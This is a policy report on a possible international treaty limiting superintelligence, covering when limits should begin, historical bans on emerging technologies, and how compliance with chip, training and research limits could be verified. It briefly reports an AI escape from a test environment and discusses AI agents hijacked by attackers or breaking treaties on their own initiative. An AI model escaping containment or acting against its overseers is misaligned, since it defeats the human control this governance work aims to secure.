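Besides the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do, Scher and colleagues point to the speed of progress. They think that once AI takes over AI research, progress to superhuman systems might take only months or a few years. One of the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

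The attack can also support the opposite view, that governments can respond as weaker systems cause smaller accidents. It gave the world a warning from a system that was far from able to destroy humanity. Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", even though he thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years.

People respond more slowly than this objection assumes. OpenAI had signs of trouble from late May and still let the test run into July. Governments are slower. The Convention on Cybercrime took almost three years to enter into force after countries began signing it. If nobody had drafted a treaty, even two years of clear warning would be too little time to write one and bring it into force. This premise is the strongest of the five.

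#### Interests that harden

Banning a powerful AI system before anyone has built it takes away only what people hope to gain from it. Once a company owns the system, a ban also takes something away from the customers and employees who depend on it, and from an army that may want it.

However, investors have already paid a great deal for that hope. Several leading companies explicitly aim to build superintelligence, so they would already resist a ban. Waiting could even help a treaty, because accidents create victims who demand rules. The United States tightened its drug laws in 1962 after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly in other countries. The premise is therefore only partly right. Companies' interests will probably become stronger, but states have already missed the time when opposition was weak, and an accident might do more than acting early to overcome it.

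#### Not knowing who would win

People find it easier to agree on fair rules before they know who will benefit. In 1989, the political scientist Oran Young made this point about environmental agreements. States that can't tell who will build superintelligence first might accept a ban for the same reason.

The leading states may each refuse an agreement because they expect to win the race. Suppose being first is worth 100 to a state and nothing to its rival, while an agreement to wait and share the gains is worth 50 to each. If the United States thinks it has a 70% chance of being first, racing is worth 70 to it, so it refuses. China might make a similar calculation, although the two estimates can't both be right.

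The danger of the technology can change whether the United States does better to race or to agree. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence harms everyone, in which case each state loses 200. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 200 = 43 to the United States, which would do better to agree. If the chance is 5%, racing is worth 56.5 and the United States would race.

Although the numbers are invented, uncertainty about the winner seems to matter less than shared fear of the result. Most countries don't expect to win. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence, argues that everyone would share the risks but not the benefits unless development followed a global consensus. That gives smaller states a good reason to support a treaty. For the United States and China, this is the weakest of the five premises.

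#### Writing the rule now

Ball doubts that drafters can define superintelligence without banning useful technology. In the debate with Tegmark, he imagined an AI that had solved the great open problems in mathematics and was better than any lawyer or programmer, yet posed none of the risks that worry Tegmark. A legal definition of superintelligence might forbid such a system. He also argued that researchers can't tell whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would then need an exception for an approved group, which would hold a monopoly.

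Tegmark replied that a law does not need to define superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that a powerful system is safe enough, as drug companies do before they sell a medicine. If a company could not show that its system would stay under control, it could not go ahead.

Ball answered that aviation regulators check specific claims about a plane's parts, such as the alloy in a turbine blade, and do not ask the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody knows which claims would establish the safety of a system that can do almost anything. He also feared that people whose jobs AI threatened would use the approval process to block it.

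Drafters could write Tegmark's rule today, as he says, but nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligent system is controllable, so no company could comply and the rule would in practice be a ban. Ball's worry about research is harder to dismiss. A treaty could let approved laboratories build partial systems under safeguards, but the Hugging Face attack showed how badly a test with safeguards can go wrong.

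### Limits that wait for a trigger

Drafters could also write limits that take effect only after a specified event. In a footnote to their draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mention that governments might prefer steps that let AI research continue but keep open the option of stopping it. They advise against this because they doubt the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

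Whether they are right depends largely on the choice of trigger, which must be visible to governments and happen before the danger does. A high score on a test of AI research skills would come early, but a poor score might only mean that the testers had prompted the system badly. An escape from a test environment is easier to recognise, but in late May 2026 only OpenAI knew that one had happened. A rise in the share of research that AI does without human help may be the most relevant sign, but companies would measure it themselves.

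The treaty would also have to specify who decides whether the trigger has occurred. If the parties had to vote to start the limits, a state that was ahead in AI development would have a strong reason to delay the vote. The limits could instead start automatically and end after 60 days unless the parties voted to keep them, so a false alarm would delay developers by about two months.

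## Have states regulated technologies before they were in use?

A ban on superintelligence would have precedents. Since 1899, states have written rules for weapons and activities that hardly existed at the time, namely bombs dropped from the air, nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed, artificial storms, blinding lasers, and mining on the Moon and the ocean floor. Some of these treaties have held for half a century. In other cases, the states that mattered most stayed out or abandoned the rules once the technology began to work or seemed likely to be profitable.

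### Bombs from balloons

In 1899, governments at a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to launch "projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. Balloons were poor weapons at the time. During its 1849 siege of Venice, Austria sent over paper balloons carrying explosives, and some blew back and exploded above the Austrian lines. An American delegate, Captain Crozier, argued that such bombs would hit people who had nothing to do with the war. He proposed the time limit because he expected the technology to improve, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026).

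France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia all ratified the declaration, but Britain did not. Russia and Japan did not bomb each other from the air when they went to war in 1904, although neither had an aircraft that could have done it well. The declaration expired in September 1905.

By the time a second conference met in 1907, engineers had built airships that pilots could steer. France, the leading air power, now opposed renewal. According to a newspaper report reproduced in Papers Past's *The Peace Convention*, thirty powers voted in favour in an early vote, five voted against and nine abstained, and Germany would agree only if everyone did. The conference still produced a new declaration, to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so the declaration is formally still in force. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it, and both had negligible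 air forces.

In 1911 Italian airmen dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya. When a British member of parliament asked whether the two sides had kept to the declaration, the foreign secretary replied that Italy had never signed it and that the Sultan had not ratified it (Hansard (1911)). In 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

In 1907 the air powers did accept adding the words "by any means whatsoever" to the existing prohibition on attacking undefended towns. The rule therefore covers aeroplanes, missiles and drones without naming them, but it does not protect defended towns.

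### Weapons in places nobody had armed

The United States and the Soviet Union had long-range missiles and satellites but had not stationed nuclear weapons in orbit when the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in 1967. Article IV forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes. It does not define weapons of mass destruction, and it allows nuclear missiles to pass through space on their way to a target, as Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains.

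All the major space powers joined the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Almost at once, the Soviet Union pushed the limits of the treaty's wording by testing a missile that could enter orbit and drop its warhead before completing a full orbit. American officials decided that the tests did not break the treaty. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon into orbit since, although in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing one to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. States gave up little by joining, because a bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to maintain and aim than a missile in a silo.

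The Seabed Treaty of 1971 followed the same pattern. No country had fixed nuclear weapons to the ocean floor, and President Nixon wanted to "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to the treaty's history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Soviet Union proposed removing all military installations from the seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast, but the United States refused because it relied on submarine systems for its defence. The final text bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction placed on the seabed beyond that distance, along with installations designed for them. Submarines may still carry nuclear missiles anywhere, and a launcher on the seabed would have been a poor substitute because submarines can move and hide. More than 90 states have joined, and by 1992 governments saw no need for further review conferences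 (FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*).

The 1977 convention on environmental modification covered a technology that partly existed. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to prolong the rains and wash out enemy supply routes, but nobody could make a hurricane or an earthquake. The convention forbids the hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Negotiators agreed separately that "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" means months, or about a season. An army that caused one cloudburst over one road might therefore not break the convention, unless the damage was severe.

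The convention has 78 parties. According to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, some governments tried to clarify or delete the three conditions during the negotiations and again at the review conferences, without reaching consensus. When the UN later asked whether the parties wanted a third review conference, fewer than ten said yes. Chatham House's *Geoengineering* (2022) argues that governments urgently need to return to the subject as the planet warms, and notes that meeting any one of the three conditions is enough for a breach. No party is known to have used a banned technique, though armies have had easier ways to cause destruction than changing the climate.

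### Lasers that blind

By 1995 the United States and China were developing lasers meant to injure people's eyes. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned that such weapons would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that manufacturers were about to export them on a large scale. That October the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol that forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness as one of their combat functions. The protocol still lets armies use lasers to aim, measure distances or kill, and it does not expressly ban making blinding lasers.

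More than 100 states, including the United States and China, have joined the protocol banning blinding laser weapons, and no army is known to have used one in war. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memo written with a Harvard law clinic, traces part of this success to fear of proliferation. Experts consulted by the ICRC expected rich countries to keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Armies came to think they would be safer if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did.

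### Mines on the Moon

By 1979, when states adopted the Moon Agreement, astronauts and robots had brought back lunar rocks, but nobody had a serious plan to mine the Moon. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind". The parties promised that once mining was "about to become feasible", they would set up an international system to govern it.

Fewer than 20 states have ever joined the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China have not. Saudi Arabia left in 2024. American space enthusiasts lobbied the Senate against the agreement because they feared it would keep private companies off the Moon. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own the resources they extract in space.

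Postponing the detailed rules did not make the agreement more acceptable. Potential investors knew that a future conference would decide how to share their profits but could not know the terms.

### Mines on the ocean floor

States agreed on detailed rules for deep-seabed mining before the industry existed. Potato-sized lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the ocean floor several kilometres down. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned that technically advanced countries could divide the seabed among themselves, and proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. Many people expected mining to become profitable soon. In 1978 a group of companies raised about 800 tonnes of the lumps from the Pacific in a trial, but there was still no commercial mine when the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which contained the rules, opened for signature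 in December 1982.

The convention defined its object by place, as the seabed beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. It created an International Seabed Authority to license miners, and its drafters filled many pages with rules for them:

- A company had to identify an area large enough for two mines. The Authority would keep one half for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining business.
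- The company had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market.
- The company had to pay a fixed fee of $1 million a year, even before it produced anything.
- Seabed mines together could not exceed a production ceiling, which protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

For an initial period, the ceiling on seabed mining was the growth in world nickel consumption over roughly the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If consumption rose from 1 million to 1.1 million tonnes before mining began and then to 1.2 million, the ceiling would be 100,000 + 60,000 = 160,000 tonnes.

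President Reagan refused to sign the convention, objecting to the ceiling, the forced sale of technology and the possibility that other states could later amend the rules without American consent. Britain and West Germany also did not sign. Metal prices stayed too low for seabed mining to be profitable. By November 1993 sixty states, nearly all of them developing countries, had ratified the convention, so it would enter into force a year later without most of the countries able to mine the seabed or fund the Authority.

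Governments therefore changed the rules before the rules took effect. An agreement of July 1994 cancelled the production ceiling, the duty to sell technology, the million-dollar fee and the requirement that states fund the Enterprise's first mine. It also reserved a council seat for the United States if it joined. The convention took effect in November 1994, and any state that joined after that also accepted the changes. Germany, Britain and Japan became parties, but the US Senate never approved the convention.

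The convention kept its definition and licensing system but lost the clauses based on forecasts of the industry. By mid-2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but none for commercial mining, and its members were still negotiating the mining rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under American law, bypassing the Authority. Large-scale mining under those licences would be the first serious test of the system that Pardo proposed almost sixty years ago.

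### Why some of these treaties held

The table rates each treaty on four possible explanations of its success. The ratings describe expectations when states signed, except where a date is given.

| Treaty | Military value | Could others see a breach? | Definition | Commercial stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Low in 1899, high by 1907 | Yes | Broad | Low | Expired in 1905, and most air powers refused to renew it |
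| Outer space weapons, 1967 | Low for bombs in orbit | Partly, because others can track a satellite but not easily see inside | Narrow | Low | Has held so far |
| Seabed weapons, 1971 | Low | Partly | Narrow | Low | Has held so far |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Low | Hardly, because storms also occur naturally | Broad, but with a damage threshold | Low | No known breach |
| Moon resources, 1979 | Low | Yes | Broad | High hopes | Major space powers stayed out |
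| Deep-sea mining, 1982 | Low | Yes | Clear, by place | High hopes | Rewritten in 1994, with the United States still outside |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Moderate | Partly, because doctors see the injuries but not the designer's aim | Narrow | Low | Has held so far |

Low military value best explains why states agreed to the weapons treaties. The balloon declaration is close to a natural experiment, because its wording hardly changed between 1899 and 1907 while aircraft improved. France, Russia, Germany, Italy and Japan accepted the ban in 1899, when the weapon was useless, and rejected it in 1907.

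How easily violations can be detected explains very little about whether these treaties held. The balloon declaration failed even though everyone can see bombs fall from an airship. The convention on environmental modification has no known breach, although outsiders would struggle to prove that an enemy had caused a drought. Detection probably matters most when a state wants a weapon but would give it up if its rivals did too, and few of these treaties faced that situation.

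The definitions are narrow partly because states wanted to keep weapons with military value. Negotiators got agreement on space and the seabed by leaving out missiles and submarines, which the superpowers wanted to keep. Narrow definitions also reassure people who use a technology for other purposes. Several governments supported the laser protocol on condition that it left other military lasers alone, and it also left room for civilian uses such as eye surgery, where lasers are now routine. But a narrow ban restrains states less and can become outdated. According to an article on the legal site Just Security, the case for banning blinding lasers assumed that blindness could not be treated, which is gradually becoming less true as medicine advances.

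Treaties on the Moon and the deep sea ran into trouble because of commercial interests, although little was at stake militarily. The profits were hypothetical, but the prospect of them was enough to keep the United States out of both treaties. Rules on sharing the profits also made it easier to organise opposition, because companies could point to exactly what they would lose.

A ban can appear to succeed because no state wanted the technology. Compliance with a ban on seabed missiles doesn't show whether a state is holding back or was never interested. Lists of early treaties also omit proposals that governments rejected. Russia's programme for the 1899 conference suggested banning submarines and bombs dropped from balloons, but of the two, the delegates agreed to ban only the bombs. Some navies already saw submarines as useful, and fifteen years later submarines were sinking ships in the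 First World War.

Evidence of restraint is stronger when a government gives up a technology it was developing. The protocol banning blinding lasers offers some evidence of this kind, because the United States and China both had programmes when they accepted the ban. But armies kept lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which often serve the same purpose.

### Is the laser ban a model for autonomous weapons?

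Campaigners often cite the laser protocol as proof that states can ban autonomous weapons in time. Law professor Crootof (2015) disagrees in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She combined her own study of past bans with a similar one by Sean Watts and listed twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective, armies have not yet adopted it, something else can do the same job, or others can identify violations.

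Crootof counts only one of the twelve factors, pressure from civil society, as favouring a ban on autonomous weapons. The others weigh against a ban, are inconclusive or do not apply. Armies already use such weapons, and violations would be hard to identify. Blinding lasers were different because states knew exactly what they were giving up and had alternatives. She thinks autonomous weapons are closer to crossbows and submarines, which states tried and failed to ban. She recommends regulating them through a framework convention, with protocols on subjects such as accountability.

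The 2015 memo she criticised had already acknowledged that autonomous weapons could transform war in a way that blinding lasers could not, and concluded that this made an early ban more urgent. Human Rights Watch (2016) repeated the argument and added that armies are reluctant to give up a weapon once they have invested in it, especially if competitors have it. It also pointed out that negotiators of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions settled the exact definitions only at the end, and that opponents had called those treaties impossible too.

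Crootof asks whether states will accept a ban, while this reply mostly concerns whether they should. A weapon that could transform war is more dangerous to leave unregulated, and for the same reason governments are less willing to give it up. The examples of mines and cluster munitions are relevant to her question, because armies had used both for decades before most states banned them. They show that a ban can succeed even when several of her factors weigh against it, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Her list also draws twelve factors from a small number of historical bans, so it is more useful for raising doubts than for predicting a result.

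Her scepticism has held up reasonably well so far. Eleven years after her article, the United States and Russia still opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

### Where AI fits

How much AI resembles the successful cases depends on what a treaty would forbid. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would resemble the Seabed Treaty. The banned system could be defined narrowly, no company depends on selling one, and most commanders would probably not want one. Outsiders could hardly check compliance, but that did not make the treaties on weapons in space or environmental modification fail.

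A cap on training runs has much more in common with the cases that failed. Governments and companies expect large gains from better models, and a cap would be a broad rule. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. A cap would face both the military appeal that ended the balloon ban and the commercial hopes that damaged the deep-sea rules. AI companies also have far more to lose than the mining companies did in 1982, since they already earn billions from their models.

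Any fixed number in an AI treaty could become outdated, as the nickel ceiling in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention did. The convention's drafters overestimated how quickly seabed mining would develop, and the drafters of an AI treaty could as easily underestimate how quickly training methods will improve.

AI also differs from most of these technologies in who controls it. States owned the missiles and most of the satellites, so a government that signed a treaty could largely comply on its own. But BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that private companies lead AI development. Deep-sea mining is again the nearest parallel, because private firms held the technology and their governments defended them.

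Superintelligence is the hardest technology to compare with these precedents. As with bombs in orbit, no one already relies on it. But governments that expect to control it will see it as a decisive weapon, as France saw airships in 1907. Governments that expect to lose control of it have as little reason to want it as the Austrians had to want balloons that drifted back over their own lines. The laser talks suggest that armies can change their minds about a weapon before it spreads if they become convinced they could not keep the advantage. But those armies had a prototype and a good idea of what it did to a human eye, and there is no comparable evidence about superintelligence.

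## How could governments check that the rules are kept?

Some older bans held even though outsiders could hardly check compliance, because few states wanted what they had given up. But many governments want powerful AI, and each would suspect its rivals of building it in secret. An AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence that parties are keeping their promises. The table lists what that evidence would be for five kinds of promise.

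| A promise about | Evidence of compliance | Who holds it | Reliability today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Sales records, electricity use, satellite images and visits | Chip makers, power companies, owners and intelligence agencies | Good for very large sites, poor for clusters under about 100 chips |
| Training runs | Code, training data and measurements of what the chips did | The developer and the data centre | Fair if inspectors are always on site |
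| Research | Code, experiment records and what researchers tell inspectors | Researchers and their employers | Fair for known companies, poor for small secret teams |
| Test results | The test records, or a repeat of the test by outsiders | The developer | Fair if outsiders can be sure they have the right model |
| Uses | Records of what people asked a system to do and what it did | The company, army or agency that runs it | Fair for commercial services, poor for armies and spies |

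### Finding the chips

Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas or files, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with hardware. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and give each party 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into sites that the party has declared to the treaty's agency. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters might have to move into a shared building, where their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

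Each party would also give the agency a register of these chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction, since somebody might repair it.

Other governments could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records and satellite images. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts without cooling, and a site that uses that much power needs substations and transmission lines that satellites can see. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as five electric kettles. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Their timetable allows until the second year to register clusters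 close to the 16-chip limit, although the treaty text requires it within 120 days. Other parties would then have to judge whether a register was incomplete because officials were slow or because someone was hiding chips.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This would not account for chips whose location is already unknown. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

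### Why 16 chips?

The limit follows from the speed of the chips. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them can perform about 1.58 × 10^16. At that speed, 10^24 operations take about two years and 10^22 take 7.3 days. Chips rarely run at full speed for long. Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming that the chips reach half their top speed but use 8-bit numbers, which they handle twice as fast.

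| Number of H100s | Time for 10^22 FLOP, where reporting begins | Time for 10^23 FLOP, the cap on further training of older models | Time for 10^24 FLOP, the cap on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

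An owner of 16 chips would need two years to reach the cap on new models, and by then better models would probably have made the result uninteresting. The 16-chip limit gives much less protection against someone illegally improving an older model, which would take ten weeks. A very large data centre could exceed the cap in an afternoon. Yearly visits would be useless there, so the draft requires continuous monitoring.

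A lower limit would catch more violations but would be harder to enforce and affect more ordinary owners. Scher and colleagues say that the limit may still have to fall to eight.

### Inspections at short notice

A government that suspected a secret data centre could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a site that the host has not declared. Once the treaty's Executive Council approved the request, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, foreign officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such visits a year.

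However, the council, initially just the United States and China, would approve inspections by consensus. The draft doesn't stop a member from voting on inspections of its own territory, so either country could apparently block them. By contrast, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the AI council adopted this rule with only two members, nobody could vote when one accused the other, so inspections would have to go ahead automatically.

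Even a well-designed right to request inspections may go unused. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. As another safeguard, the draft would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort, with access to everything the agency learned.

### What are the chips doing?

After locating a data centre, inspectors would have to find out what it computes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task of verification into four questions:

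- Did the owner train each declared model, and produce its outputs, in the way it claims?
- Do the declared models, data and code follow the rules?
- Does the declared work account for everything the chips in known data centres did?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

A government that wanted to cheat would do so where detection was least likely, so the four answers are only as good as the weakest one.

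Suppose a company declares that a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips spent June answering customers' questions with an old model. Inspectors could pick random entries from its log, repeat that work on computers they trust and check whether the results match. If 5% of the entries were false and the inspectors repeated 60 of them, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If 1% were false, the chance would be 45%.

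The inspectors could then compare the declared work with the electricity the site had used. If their estimate could be wrong by 5%, they could miss the work of 500 chips, which at full speed could perform 10^24 operations in 23 days. They would need much more precise measurements or other evidence.

Physical limits on hardware could make checking simpler. With current methods, chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run a finished one. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips, so that a data centre could serve customers but not carry out a large training run. If the agency still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

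Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. Each could, if fully developed, provide separate evidence of compliance.

| Layer | How it works | Ready today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | People inside a secret project report it | Yes | Few people may know about the project, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Yes | People may lie convincingly |
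| National intelligence | Agencies intercept messages and recruit sources | Yes | Other countries can't easily check the findings |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange, and software compares it with the declared work | No | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Instruments measure power use, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | No | The method still has unsolved technical problems |
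| Security features in chips | The chip itself records what it runs | Only in part, because existing features serve ordinary cybersecurity | Governments may distrust the manufacturer or have to replace older chips |

The team found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty it identified, but it expects that states could get round the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The methods are meant only for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. The team published the study as a working paper before formal peer review.

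Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip security features able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress. In the meantime, a treaty would need people on site. The US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines the agency's methods one by one as a possible guide for AI. The comparison works best for hardware, because a camera can show that nobody has removed a chip but not what the chip is computing.

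*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements and ways to verify them. Its assumptions about the technology and the politics are deliberately pessimistic, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed. That is a sensible way to judge verification methods, since one that works only between friendly governments would add little trust.

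### Checking a ban on research

The draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, which leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 measures that could help, though he acknowledges that five of them, such as public warnings from national leaders, are not verification in the usual sense.

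For secret projects, he relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A treaty could pay informants, as the US financial regulator does, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would also cancel contract terms that stop employees from reporting violations, and offer asylum to informants and their families.

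At known AI companies, software could scan the code and alert inspectors only when it found signs of forbidden research. Checking the code for training runs on monitored chips against the draft's whitelist of methods could also reveal illegal research done elsewhere.

The main difficulty is that research often needs little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 study of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, which is half the limit for unmonitored clusters. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. However, researchers would eventually need bigger clusters to test their ideas at scale, and inspectors would be monitoring most of those.

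Scher is uncertain how well all this would work. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Whistleblower channels, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start soon, but most checks on how chips are used need much more development.

He worries most about secret data centres, especially if AI systems take over the research and leave few people who could report a hidden project. But this would make inspection easier in one way, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

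### Checking test results and uses

Even when states agree on how to test a model, they need to know that the tested model is the one the company uses. Baker and colleagues point out that outsiders who test only public products learn nothing about models kept in-house. Security features in chips might eventually produce a reliable record of which model was tested. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agency would do the testing itself and could give governments a summary of the results without sharing the model.

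Whoever runs an AI system holds most of the evidence about how it is used. Many AI companies already scan their customers' requests for forbidden uses, but Scher expects it would be hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the scanning covers everything. Checking an army's uses would be harder still, because an army has no customers and has good reasons for secrecy. A single AI agent attacking a power grid might need only a few chips, so monitoring large data centres would probably miss it. For military uses, governments would have to rely mainly on intelligence and on investigations after an attack.

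### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors who saw enough to confirm that a training run was legal might also learn how to copy it. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this as a trade-off between security and transparency that has undermined earlier arms control agreements. In a study produced by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues note that a scheme suitable for traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

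Negotiators dealt with this problem during the Cold War by limiting what inspectors could see. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh trucks leaving certain factories, and sometimes X-ray them, but could not go inside the factories. This worked because missiles are large and heavy, whereas an AI model is a file, so inspectors at a data centre's gate would learn very little.

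Baker and colleagues propose automating the most sensitive part of the inspection. Both sides would vet the monitoring devices, and a small group of computers secured by both would analyse the data. Inspectors could then learn whether the work complied with the rules without seeing the model or the training data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is also hopeful that new tools can make rules credible without exposing secrets. The proposal is promising, but engineers still have to build much of the equipment, and each government would have to trust that its rival had not tampered with it.

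Scher and colleagues propose a simpler compromise, in which foreign inspectors would get less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but a suspicious government would especially want to inspect those sites. They also warn that other parties might consider the different treatment unfair.

### Agents that obey treaties

A government might need fewer inspections if its AI agents refused to break the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that have learned to follow the text of a particular treaty. They would carry out their users' instructions unless doing so would violate that treaty. The proposal is mainly for agents that governments themselves use.

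The paper argues that without such a restriction, AI agents could make treaties less reliable. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution, but an agent loyal only to its government might do none of these things. It could also break a treaty without orders if it judged that this would help its government, and other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the violation. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

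Suppose two states promised not to attack each other's power grids and designed their AI agents to keep that promise. If the design worked, an agent would refuse a general's order to attack and would not attack on its own initiative. This would protect the treaty against rogue officers as well as faulty software.

Restricting an agent in this way would not prove that the state was keeping its promise, though. Human hackers could still attack, and so could another agent without the restriction. To rule out a second agent, foreign inspectors would have to know what software the state was running on all its computers, a problem they already face with chips and test results. The restriction might also fail. The paper warns that attackers can hijack agents and that developers struggle to make AI systems obey rules reliably. Each state might also teach its agents its own reading of a disputed clause,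 so the paper considers special bodies to interpret such treaties. Agents of this kind could make a violation less likely, but other governments would still need independent evidence.

### Could monitoring serve repression?

A system for finding forbidden AI work could also help a government find dissidents. Scher's list includes intrusive measures, such as monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secure offices where staff may not bring their own phones. Software that checked every chatbot request for illegal research could just as easily look for criticism of the government. Scher warns that without safeguards, officials could misuse the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

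Screening for violators could also flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 20 of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences were secretly breaking the rules, and inspectors gave everyone a lie detector test that caught 80% of the guilty and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. The test would flag 16 violators and about 7,000 innocent people. Scher suggests using weak signals like this only to prompt further investigation, but an investigation can itself ruin a career.

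Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence in one company's hands would threaten freedom more than government checks would. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance, and that states could limit any new powers through narrow rules, transparency and shared control. Existing surveillance is a poor defence of more surveillance, since many people think it already goes too far.

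Some ways of checking compliance intrude on privacy much more than others. A government learns almost nothing about its citizens by counting the chips in a few large data centres, but it could learn a great deal by checking researchers' jobs or reading chatbot requests. A treaty that only capped large training runs could therefore be much less intrusive than one that also restricted research or private uses. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large computing projects and require several parties to approve any enforcement step, such as disabling chips.

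Repression would also make verification less reliable. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, because whistleblowing works only if people dare to speak. In a country with a free press and independent courts, the absence of reports about a secret project would be some evidence that none existed, but it would be very weak evidence in a country that imprisons informants.

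## When would limits on AI development be lifted?

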